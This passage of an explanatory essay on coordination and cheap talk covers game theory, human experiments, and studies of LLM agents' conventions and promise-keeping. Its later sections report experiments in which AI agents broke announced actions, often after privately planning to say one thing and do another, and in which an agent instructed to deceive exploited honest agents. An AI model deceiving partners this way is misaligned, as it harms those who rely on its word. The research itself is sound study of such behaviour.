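Copies with different histories can start out disagreeing and still reach a shared convention. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no reward for agreeing and no instruction to do so.

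For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent has about a 60% chance of joining the majority, which only maintains the split. With a β of 3, the chance is about 77%, so the majority tends to grow. A group can reach full agreement within a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

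For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still high enough for agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. All of these models are now old. De Marzo cautions in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination and not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

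The reason for the limit is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to how models judge which side is ahead from a long list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and linked the decline to the social setting of the prompt. If the first explanation is right, showing agents a tally instead of a list should allow larger groups to agree.

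In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) rewarded agreement only between two agents at a time. In their main experiment, they randomly paired agents from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a population. Populations of each of the four models tested, three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on a single shared letter, as did populations of up to 200 agents.

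Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents without any history showed no preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 70B chose each about half the time in its first meeting. It then usually kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, this difference had shifted the population towards M. Testing agents individually, before they had any history, would have missed the bias.

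Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 70B population to 67% in one Llama 2 70B population. A convention was harder to overturn if it used the letter the model favoured. In Llama 3.1 70B, the convention on the less favoured letter collapsed without any of these agents.

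## When is a message about intentions worth believing?

Agents that can talk may not need a convention or an option that stands out. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they don't talk and the station is the town's obvious meeting place, they might both go there and get a poor meal. But if Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, Roberto has good reason to believe her, because she wants him to go wherever she is really going.

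Susan's message is cheap talk: she gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and Roberto can't check it before he acts. It is easy to believe because her interests match his. An agent deciding whether to join a risky plan has more reason to be suspicious.

### Why a message can always be ignored

In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. The firm gets 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally also gets nothing from a mismatch, so in one equilibrium she tells the truth and the firm acts on it.

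In another equilibrium, the firm ignores what Sally says and always offers her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to the firm on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Since her message makes no difference, she may as well say things unrelated to her ability, and then the firm is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. So adding a message channel to the running example never removes the equilibrium where both agents hold back.

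Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible in Sally's case. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a message, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They may disbelieve the message, but they don't treat it as noise. The Hanabi agents trained by self-play had no such common starting point.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a sender with a limited motive to exaggerate can still convey some information, as long as the message is vague. Suppose only B knows how much computing time its task needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 hour, and A decides how much to grant. A wants to grant exactly what the task needs, B wants 0.1 hours more, and each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and what it wants. B can't credibly report an exact figure. If A believed it, B would add 0.1, and if A subtracted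 0.1 to compensate, B would add 0.2.

But suppose B says only "a little" or "a lot", and A responds with 0.15 or 0.65 hours. If B needs 0.3 hours, it would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it prefers 0.15 when it needs less than 0.3 and 0.65 when it needs more. A therefore learns whether the need is below or above 0.3, and its two grants are the midpoints of those ranges, which is the best it can do with that information. B would still like to exaggerate slightly, but its only way to exaggerate is to say "a lot" when it needs less than 0.3, and that would get it a grant further from what it wants.

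The number of distinct messages that can work falls as interests diverge. In this example, N messages are possible only if the extra time B wants is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)) hours. B can use up to seven messages if it wants 0.01 hours more than it needs, three if it wants 0.05 more, and two if it wants 0.1 more. If it wants 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible.

### Two tests of a promise

Sally can't change her ability by talking about it, but an agent that promises to join can still change its mind. Farrell and Rabin therefore use two tests for statements about intentions. A promise is self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed wants to keep it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants to be believed when the promise is true and not when it is false.

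The table shows the results of both tests for "I will join", assuming that a partner joins if it believes the promise and holds back otherwise.

| Version | Sender believed: keeps promise / breaks it | Sender holds back: believed / not believed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| 2 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 6 |
| 3 | 10 / 14 | 14 / 6 |

In version 1 the promise is self-committing and barely self-signalling, because an agent that plans to hold back gets 6 whatever its partner does, so lying neither helps nor hurts it. In version 2 the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, since a liar gains 2 if its partner believes the promise. In version 3 the promise is neither. A partner would do better by holding back even if it believed the promise, so the promise shouldn't affect either agent's choice.

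### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a self-committing promise can still be worthless. Suppose that in version 2, A thinks B is 60% likely to join, which is below A's threshold of 75%. B then says it will join. B would want to say this just as much if it planned to hold back as if it planned to join. The promise is equally likely in both cases, so A should still think B is 60% likely to join, and should hold back. This argument helped persuade Harsanyi to drop payoff dominance in 1995.

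Joseph Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if B chooses its action before its message. But if B sends its message first and expects A to believe it, B does better by joining (10 instead of 8), which gives A some reason to believe the promise. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring the players to the better equilibrium.

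Both positions are consistent. Aumann's argument shows that the promise can't reveal a decision B has already made. But believing the promise isn't necessarily a mistake, because agents that always promise to join, believe each other and then join are also in equilibrium. Whether agents believe and keep such promises depends on what they expect, and theory alone doesn't determine that.

### Promises in the laboratory

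To test Aumann's argument, Clark and colleagues had 160 people in Manchester play ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, both players announced their intended choices simultaneously before choosing. Players earned 1,000 points each if both joined, and a player who joined alone earned nothing. In one game, holding back always earned 800, as in version 1. In the other, it earned 900 if the partner joined and 700 if not, as in version 2. The average points in the last two rows follow from the outcome shares.

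| | Like version 1 | Like version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both joined, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both joined, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both promised to join, and both did | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
| Average points, without messages | 684 | 649 |
| Average points, with messages | 886 | 638 |

People promised to join about equally often in the two games, but kept their word much less often in the second. Messages in the second game brought more pairs to the better equilibrium, but they also raised the share of pairs in which only one player joined, from 27% to 47%. On average, the people who could talk earned no more than those who couldn't.

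A third game made promises more credible, because a player who held back earned more if the partner did too. People mostly kept mutual promises to join (18 of 25), but fewer than half of all announcements were promises to join, too few to keep play from settling on holding back. Holding back together paid 900, so players had little to gain by trying for 1,000.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports a very different result in games with the same structure as version 2. In the experiment, 252 people in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners. A player who joined earned 90 if the partner also joined and 50, 10 or 0, depending on the game, if the partner held back. A player who held back earned 80 if the partner joined and 70 otherwise. The threshold beliefs ranged from about 0.67 to 0.88. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a slip of paper.

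When the sender wrote the message and then chose an action, both players joined in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% without messages. The result hardly varied with the payoff for joining alone. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. They did not. Senders kept only 7 of 71 promises to cooperate.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about order by making senders choose their action before writing the message. They still promised to join 82% of the time, but both players joined in only 38% of pairs. Of six groups, two joined almost always, two soon stopped joining and two remained mixed. When Charness treated each group as a single observation, the 38% differed significantly from the 86% but not from the 16%. The payoffs were the same in either order, so standard theory does not obviously explain the difference. Schlag and Vida,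 in *Believing when credible*, have since developed a theory in which credibility depends on when players communicate.

The payoffs don't explain why the Manchester and Barcelona results conflict. Charness repeated the second Manchester game with one-way written messages, and both players joined in 101 of 120 pairs. The remaining differences are the participants, the use of paper instead of a computer, and the number of senders. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, but two-way messages don't always do worse. Russell Cooper and co-authors had earlier run an experiment with payoffs like version 1, in which both players joined in 53% of late rounds with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling use level-k theory to show that adding a second sender can raise payoffs in some games and lower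 them in others.

Promises had an effect in both cities, although Aumann had predicted they would have none in games like version 2. His reason for distrusting them still seems to matter, since the Manchester players broke most of their promises in the one game where they could gain by lying, and the Barcelona players became much less reliable when the sender had already made a decision.

### Words against past actions

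An agent might also look at what its partner did last time. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared messages and past actions as evidence in 13 sessions of 20 people, mostly students, in Pittsburgh. Participants met a new partner each round. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent the other a message about what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what the other had chosen in the previous round with someone else.

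The stag hunt gave a fixed payoff of 55 for holding back, as in version 1, and had a threshold of 0.75. The other games were a prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where each player does best by holding out while the other gives way. The last three columns give the pair's average earnings on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 1 (the highest).

| Game | Messages that proved true | Past actions repeated | Earnings: no information | Earnings: messages | Earnings: past actions |
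|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 89% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 63% | 72% | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Messages were the better guide in the stag hunt, where players gained nothing by lying, and past actions were better in the other two games. But the differences in earnings between the two were not statistically significant. The experiment also didn't include a game like version 2, so it can't show which kind of evidence works better when a promise is self-committing but the sender still gains by lying.

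Players kept about half their promises to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, far more than in Charness's version, where breaking them paid more. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many people get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma with modest stakes into something closer to a stag hunt. An agent can't assume that its partner has such preferences. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström found in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* that even human players used messages both to coordinate and to deceive.

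A third possibility is seeing a partner's preparations. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) models hunters who inspect each other's equipment from a distance before the hunt. A hunter who sees a mismatch can call off the hunt, and both then prepare again. If the hunters can see clearly and lose little by starting again, the equilibrium in which both prepare for the safe option doesn't survive small random mistakes. This result depends on each hunter being able to call off the hunt.

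### When confirmations can go missing

Even an honest message may fail to arrive, and asking for confirmation creates a new problem, which Ariel Rubinstein described in 1989 in the electronic mail game. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the joint plan is worthless, following the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If it is worthless, joining yields 0 and holding back yields 6. Otherwise the payoffs are those of version 1. Only A learns whether the plan is worthless.

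If the plan is worthwhile, A's mail system automatically notifies B. B's system confirms, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so an exchange lasts 100 messages on average. Each agent then sees how many messages its own system sent and chooses whether to join.

If B's system has sent nothing, either the plan is worthless or A's first message was lost. The probability that the plan is worthless is about 99%, so B holds back.

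Now suppose A's system has sent exactly one message. Either that message was lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B holds back. A therefore thinks B is less than 50% likely to join, which is below A's threshold of 60%, so A holds back too. The same reasoning applies to B if its system has sent one message, then to A if its system has sent two, and so on. After 100 messages, both agents know that the plan is worthwhile, and each knows that the other knows, through many levels, but they still hold back and get 6 each.

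However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it got through, so the agents never reach common knowledge. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a discontinuity, because joining together is an equilibrium with common knowledge but not with any finite number of confirmations. The reasoning that rules out joining works only if holding back is risk-dominant. A small private doubt spreads through that reasoning much as it does in a global game.

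In a related problem from computer science, called coordinated attack, two generals can win only by attacking together and must agree by messages that may not arrive. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* recounts Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses's proof that no procedure can guarantee a coordinated attack under those conditions. But agents in version 1 need only a probability above 0.6, not a guarantee.

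Real agents may avoid Rubinstein's result for at least two reasons. First, they may not reason through the whole chain. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* shows that if agents reason only a limited number of steps, as in level-k theory, doubts at much higher levels don't affect what they do. For example, doubt about the fiftieth confirmation wouldn't affect an agent that thinks only five steps ahead.

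Second, they may use a better procedure. Suppose A's system sends one notice and B's sends no confirmation. A joins if its system sent the notice, and B joins if the notice arrived. A is then 99% sure that B will join, well above its threshold, so this is an equilibrium. The confirmations had prevented coordination, even though they seemed to make the arrangement safer. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both agents in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages are lost rarely enough.

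However, Morris (2002) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds under more realistic timing and can extend to more than two players.

### When sending a message costs something

A costly signal lowers the sender's payoff whatever the receiver does. The economist Michael Spence used education as an example. If Sally would prefer a demanding job whatever her ability, a firm can't rely on her word that she is able. The firm can still learn something from a qualification if an able person finds it worth the effort and a less able one doesn't.

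*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) tested what happens when people can choose whether to pay for a message. In Pittsburgh, 250 participants played a stag hunt for 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. Each player earned 1,000 if both joined, nothing for joining alone, and 800 for holding back, whatever the other player did. Before each round, both players could send a message at a price that varied by session.

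| Price of a message | Sent a promise to join | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a price of 10 stopped most people from sending messages, but they kept joining. At prices of 10 and 100, people joined more than 70% of the time when neither player had sent a message. The effect was already present in the first round, so people had not just learned it from earlier rounds.

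Blume and colleagues explain this with forward induction, the idea that players assume others had a sensible reason for what they have already done. Suppose everyone expects to stay silent and hold back, for 800 each. Paying 100 to promise to join makes sense only for a player who plans to join, because joining can leave that player with 900, while holding back after paying leaves 700. The partner can work this out and should believe the promise, so either player could break out of the bad equilibrium by paying. If both understand this, silence need not be a sign of doubt. At a price of 300, even a successful promise would leave only 700, so nobody has a reason to send one and the partner can infer nothing from silence.

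The evidence has limits. Only three sessions had no messages, and in one of those, people joined 85% of the time. Blume and colleagues also doubt that the result extends beyond pairs. In a separate experiment with groups of nine, they found that the rare use of costly messages could do more damage to coordination.

The price needed to make a promise credible depends on what a liar would gain. Suppose B joins if A pays to say "I will join" and holds back if A says nothing. An honest A gets 10 instead of 6, so it would pay up to 4 in any of the three versions. In version 1 a liar gains nothing from being believed, so any price between 0 and 4 works. In version 2 a liar gets 8 instead of 6 and would pay up to 2, so the price has to be between 2 and 4.

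In version 3, a liar gets 14 instead of 6, so it would give up as much as 8 to send a signal, twice as much as an honest agent would. A signal that takes the same amount from every sender therefore can't deter liars without also deterring honest agents. A signal can work in this version only if it takes at least 4 more from an agent that plans to hold back than from one that plans to join.

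## Do AI agents keep their word, and does talking help them?

Language models learn from text full of promises, so a model might keep its word even when nothing enforces it. It might also ignore what its partners announce, following Aumann's argument that a promise proves nothing if the sender would make it whether or not they planned to keep it. Experiments since late 2025 have found both honest and dishonest play, sometimes in the same model.

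### One-word messages in a stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, October 2025) reports a pilot in which groups of four agents played a stag hunt for three rounds. An agent that joined the hunt earned 10 if the other three also joined and nothing otherwise. An agent that held back always earned 3. Joining is therefore the better choice when the chance that all three others will join is above 30%. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

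Some groups mixed four older models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3). Others had two pairs of agents, with each pair from a single model family. In some runs, every agent sent the group one word before choosing.

| Group | Joining without messages | Joining with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

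The prompts differed in more than the message channel. The silent agents were told to analyse the risk of coordination failure, while the talking agents were asked whether the words they had seen signalled cooperation or a trick. These instructions may explain part of the rise from zero.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, reran the game in June 2026 with the same four models, over five rounds. With messages, individual agents joined 89% of the time, and all four joined in 77% of rounds. These rates are still high, but the rerun had no silent condition to compare them with.

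### Steadier play and more cooperative play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) is a much larger study. It followed 19,200 pairs of agents over ten rounds, using four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). In half of the pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. The main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its choice from the round before. Messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

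Judging cooperation requires the share of rounds in which both agents join, because a low switching rate does not mean that agents cooperate. Two agents that hold back in all ten rounds never switch, and neither do two that always join. Two agents that both join in one round and both hold back in the next switch every time, yet they reach the better outcome in half the rounds.

That share also rose. In the table, "joining" means taking the action that leaves both agents better off if both take it than if neither does.

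| Game | Both join, no messages | Both join, messages | Average payoff, no messages | Average payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Snowdrift (a form of chicken) | 48.3% | 75.3% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

In Harmony, joining is the better choice whatever the partner does, so an agent doesn't need a promise from its partner. Messages still raised joint joining about as much as in the stag hunt, and they can't have done this by making a partner's intentions credible.

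A likelier explanation is that messages broke the agents' habit of switching actions. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, far more switching than coin tosses would produce. With messages, Qwen agents joined in the stag hunt 92% of the time, up from 48%, and Granite agents 86% of the time, up from 57%. Gemma and Falcon agents already joined about 91% and 87% of the time without messages, and their rates barely changed.

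Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with the latest message replaced or deleted, and measured how likely each model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while four unrelated sentences, about things such as the colour of the sky, lowered it by 7.4 points. For the other three models, the real message was little or no better than the unrelated text. This test would miss any effects of messages that built up over a whole game.

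### Breaking an assigned announcement

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often AI agents keep their word. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for three to five players. The prompt included the model's own public announcement and those of the other players, and the model then made its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

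Some departures from an announced move hurt nobody. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice its own effort. Suppose a model announces 5 and the others play what they announced, the lowest being 2. If the model plays 5, it earns 6 − 10 = −4. If it drops to 2, it earns 6 − 4 = 2, and the others earn the same as before because the group's lowest effort is still 2.

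Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures into four kinds, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of departure when it was possible.

| Class | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | Cutting wasted effort in the weakest-link game | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | Ordering an expensive dish when everyone splits the bill | 38.4% |
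| Altruistic | No gain | Better | Ordering a cheap dish after announcing an expensive one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better | Overfishing a shared lake until it collapses | 19.3% |

The models took harmless gains about twice as often as harmful ones, though this may not show restraint. In the weakest-link game, for instance, some profitable departures harm the group, but the most profitable one never does, so a purely selfish player would also avoid the harm.

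Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them, so that every model would face the same scenarios. They argued that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from one it wrote itself. But the scenarios covered every possible announcement equally, including many that a player would never choose to make. A model that ignored its assigned announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini departed at exactly these rates, which average 66.7%.

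The 56.6% figure is therefore good evidence that an assigned announcement does little to constrain most models, but weak evidence of how often they would lie about their own plans. The prompts also told the models to maximise their own payout, which left little room for valuing a promise for its own sake.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the short explanations that came with 20,428 broken announcements, to find out whether the models recognised that they were breaking them. A score of 1 meant the explanation never mentioned the announcement. A 3 meant it acknowledged the change neutrally, with a word like "reconsidering", and a 4 meant it used a word like "lie" or "betray". A 5 meant it included strategic reasoning, such as that nobody would see the choice. For most models, most scores were low, and the researchers concluded that unreflective payoff-seeking was more common than deliberate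 deception.

These grades measure what a model wrote when the prompt asked for brief reasoning. A model can leave out something that affected its choice, and it had little reason to discuss an announcement it had never made.

### Promises that models write themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this limitation in a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), in which groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and made its choice after seeing all the announcements. The first round comes closest to a one-shot game, because no agent has a track record yet.

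In groups of identical models, Claude broke every first-round announcement in the diner's dilemma, a bill-splitting game. In a public goods game, where players contribute tokens to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke 97% to 100% of their announcements. But Claude kept every announcement it made in the weakest-link game, in every round. In the first round of that game, GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements and Llama broke 72%.

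Agents planned most of their broken promises in advance. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaks followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. This looks much more deliberate than the behaviour in the April study, although the planning prompt had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers unless at least one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks.

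Agents also sometimes break their word by cooperating more than they announced. Llama agents playing each other broke 98.4% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average, while GPT-5.2 agents, which ordered the expensive dish every time, earned 2.00.

### One sender that always lies

In part of their study, El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four stag hunters with a simple program that always sent the word "stag" but never joined the hunt. (Computer scientists call a participant that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously "Byzantine".) The group could never succeed, because success requires all four to join. The share of honest agents that joined fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. With two such programs, it fell from 100% to 23%.

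After the first betrayal, joining made sense only if an agent expected the one that had sent the false message to change. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually held back for the rest of the game and earned an average of 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept joining and averaged 0.45. After four failed rounds, Qwen suggested in one explanation that the repeated cooperative messages might show growing trust.

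El Mir and colleagues repeated the test with newer models as some of the players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back permanently in all 17 four-player games in which it was an honest player, but in only 8 of 14 six-player games. In one set of 13 four-player games, GPT-4o held back from the first round, before any betrayal, in 8.

A self-interested agent would have no reason to send a false message in these games, since holding back gave the sender a payoff of 3 whatever the others believed. The experiment therefore shows how agents react to sabotage or a malfunction, but not how often they would meet a liar.

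El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a false sender in which some agents could see only part of the conversation. The table shows how often all four joined.

| Words each agent could see | Agents told about the arrangement | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's (which saw all) | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that the missing messages alone did little harm, and that cooperation collapsed because agents knew some messages were hidden and began to worry about players they could not see. But the prompts also differed in other ways. Agents in the first column had to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. Agents in the second column were not told the number of players. An agent that saw only one other word could have mistaken the game for a two-player stag hunt, where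 a 30% chance that its partner would join is enough to justify cooperating.

The prompt's wording alone had a sizeable effect. When every word was visible, all four agents joined in 70%, 77% or 100% of rounds, depending on which of three prompts they received.

### When a simulator reverses some choices

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, September 2026) studied corrupted reports of other agents' choices. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, in groups of identical agents. The agents chose in turn, and each saw the reported choices of those before it. In the main setting, a plan succeeded if at least three of five agents joined. Agents that joined received 4 if the plan succeeded and nothing if it failed, while agents that held back always received 2.

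The simulator reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose to join, the simulator counted it as holding back and reported this to the others. Liu and colleagues calculated success twice, once from the agents' original choices and once from the choices the simulator carried out.

| Agents reversed | Success by original choices | Success as carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
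| 4 of 5 | 77.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the fall in the last column comes directly from reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose to join, reversing one choice leaves four joining, which is enough for the plan to succeed, but reversing four leaves only one, and the plan fails. With four agents reversed, the plan can succeed only if at least two of those four chose to hold back. Success fell by 85 points when measured by the actions carried out but by only 19 when measured by the agents' original choices, so the reversal itself accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall.

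The smaller fall suggests that discouraging reports made agents more cautious. Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to join when all the earlier reports they had seen were of joining than when none were. Most models also behaved roughly as if they had a threshold belief. Liu and colleagues compared their choices with a rule that an agent joins if joining has the higher expected payoff, using the share of agents reported as joining in the current round as the probability that each of the others will join. Across all group sizes, GPT-5.2's choices matched this rule 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

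However, the study had no five-agent games without reversals, and none in which the simulator changed only the reports. When the simulator reversed an action, it also reversed the report of it, so every report matched the action that counted. An agent that held back after seeing others hold back was therefore responding to true information, and the experiment shows more about unreliable partners than about trust in false messages. The prompt also included an instruction to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may be why so many agents kept choosing to join.

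### How far incentives explain the results

The table shows whether a promise is self-committing and whether it is self-signalling in four of the games above. The payoffs are for a group in which everyone else makes the same promise and keeps it if they believe the sender.

| Promise | Sender believed: keeps promise / breaks it | Sender plans to break it: believed / not believed | What happened |
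|---|---|---|---|
| Join a four-player stag hunt | 10 / 3 | 3 / 3 | All four joined in 77% of rounds |
| Effort of 5 in the weakest-link game | 5 / at most 4 | 0 / 0, if it plans an effort of 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 broke no announcements, GPT-5.2 57% |
| Order the cheap dish | 3 / 6.8 | 6.8 / 2 | Claude broke 100%, GPT-5.2 at least 90% |
| Contribute all 5 tokens | 7.5 / 11 | 11 / 5 | Both broke 97% to 100% |

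The first two promises are self-committing, and a liar gains nothing from being believed, as in version 1 of the running example. The last two fail both tests, as in version 3. Claude's first-round behaviour fits this division perfectly. GPT-5.2's fits less well, because it broke more than half of its announcements in a game where keeping them would have been in its interest if the others had kept theirs. It may have doubted that they would, and that doubt is enough to make a lower effort sensible.

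Incentives explain the small models' behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, messages helped as much in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise should make no difference, as in the stag hunt.

Madmoun and Lahlou varied the incentive to contribute in a four-player public goods game where players could also pay to punish each other. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out, a player got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it put in, and messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%. When the multiplier was 4, a player got back one token for each token it put in, so it lost nothing by keeping a promise to contribute. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%. In a separate test with the higher multiplier, messages raised contributions from 0% to 100% among a group of OpenAI models including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

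Madmoun and Lahlou also report that messages lowered average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens under the smaller multiplier, which they attribute to exploitation and punishment. This comparison may be unsound because the groups that exchanged messages may have played fewer rounds. Under the larger multiplier, full contributions without punishment would earn each player 800 tokens over ten rounds or 480 over six, and the reported average is exactly 480. If the groups that exchanged messages played six rounds and the silent ones ten, messages raised earnings per round under the smaller multiplier from about 18 to 21 tokens.

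An agent's instructions also affect whether it keeps its word. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) compared copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, that were given different instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with neutral instructions broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to deceive broke 84%. The prospect of further rounds gave the neutral agents a reason to keep their promises, so their low rate may not carry over to a game played only once.

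The same study shows that talk can help a liar at the expense of honest agents. In one game, four agents shared a supply of apples that shrank unless enough of them spent their turns cleaning up waste. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, messages raised the deceptive agent's average payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13 and lowered the benevolent agents' from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested apples, while the others cleaned more than they had without messages.

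Published tests of this kind do not seem to include the frontier models of late 2026. The newest models in the promise experiments are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the evidence that talk helps comes from older or smaller models. A more precise test would keep the game a stag hunt and change only what a liar gains from being believed. Clark and colleagues did this with people, who broke far more of their promises when they could gain by lying. None of the studies of AI agents described here made that comparison.

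## How does repeated play build trust?

In a single round of version 3, the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to join is worthless. But if the same two agents are likely to meet again, an agent that holds back in this round may lose its partner's cooperation in later ones. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round will follow the current one. Future payoffs are weighted by δ because later rounds may never happen.

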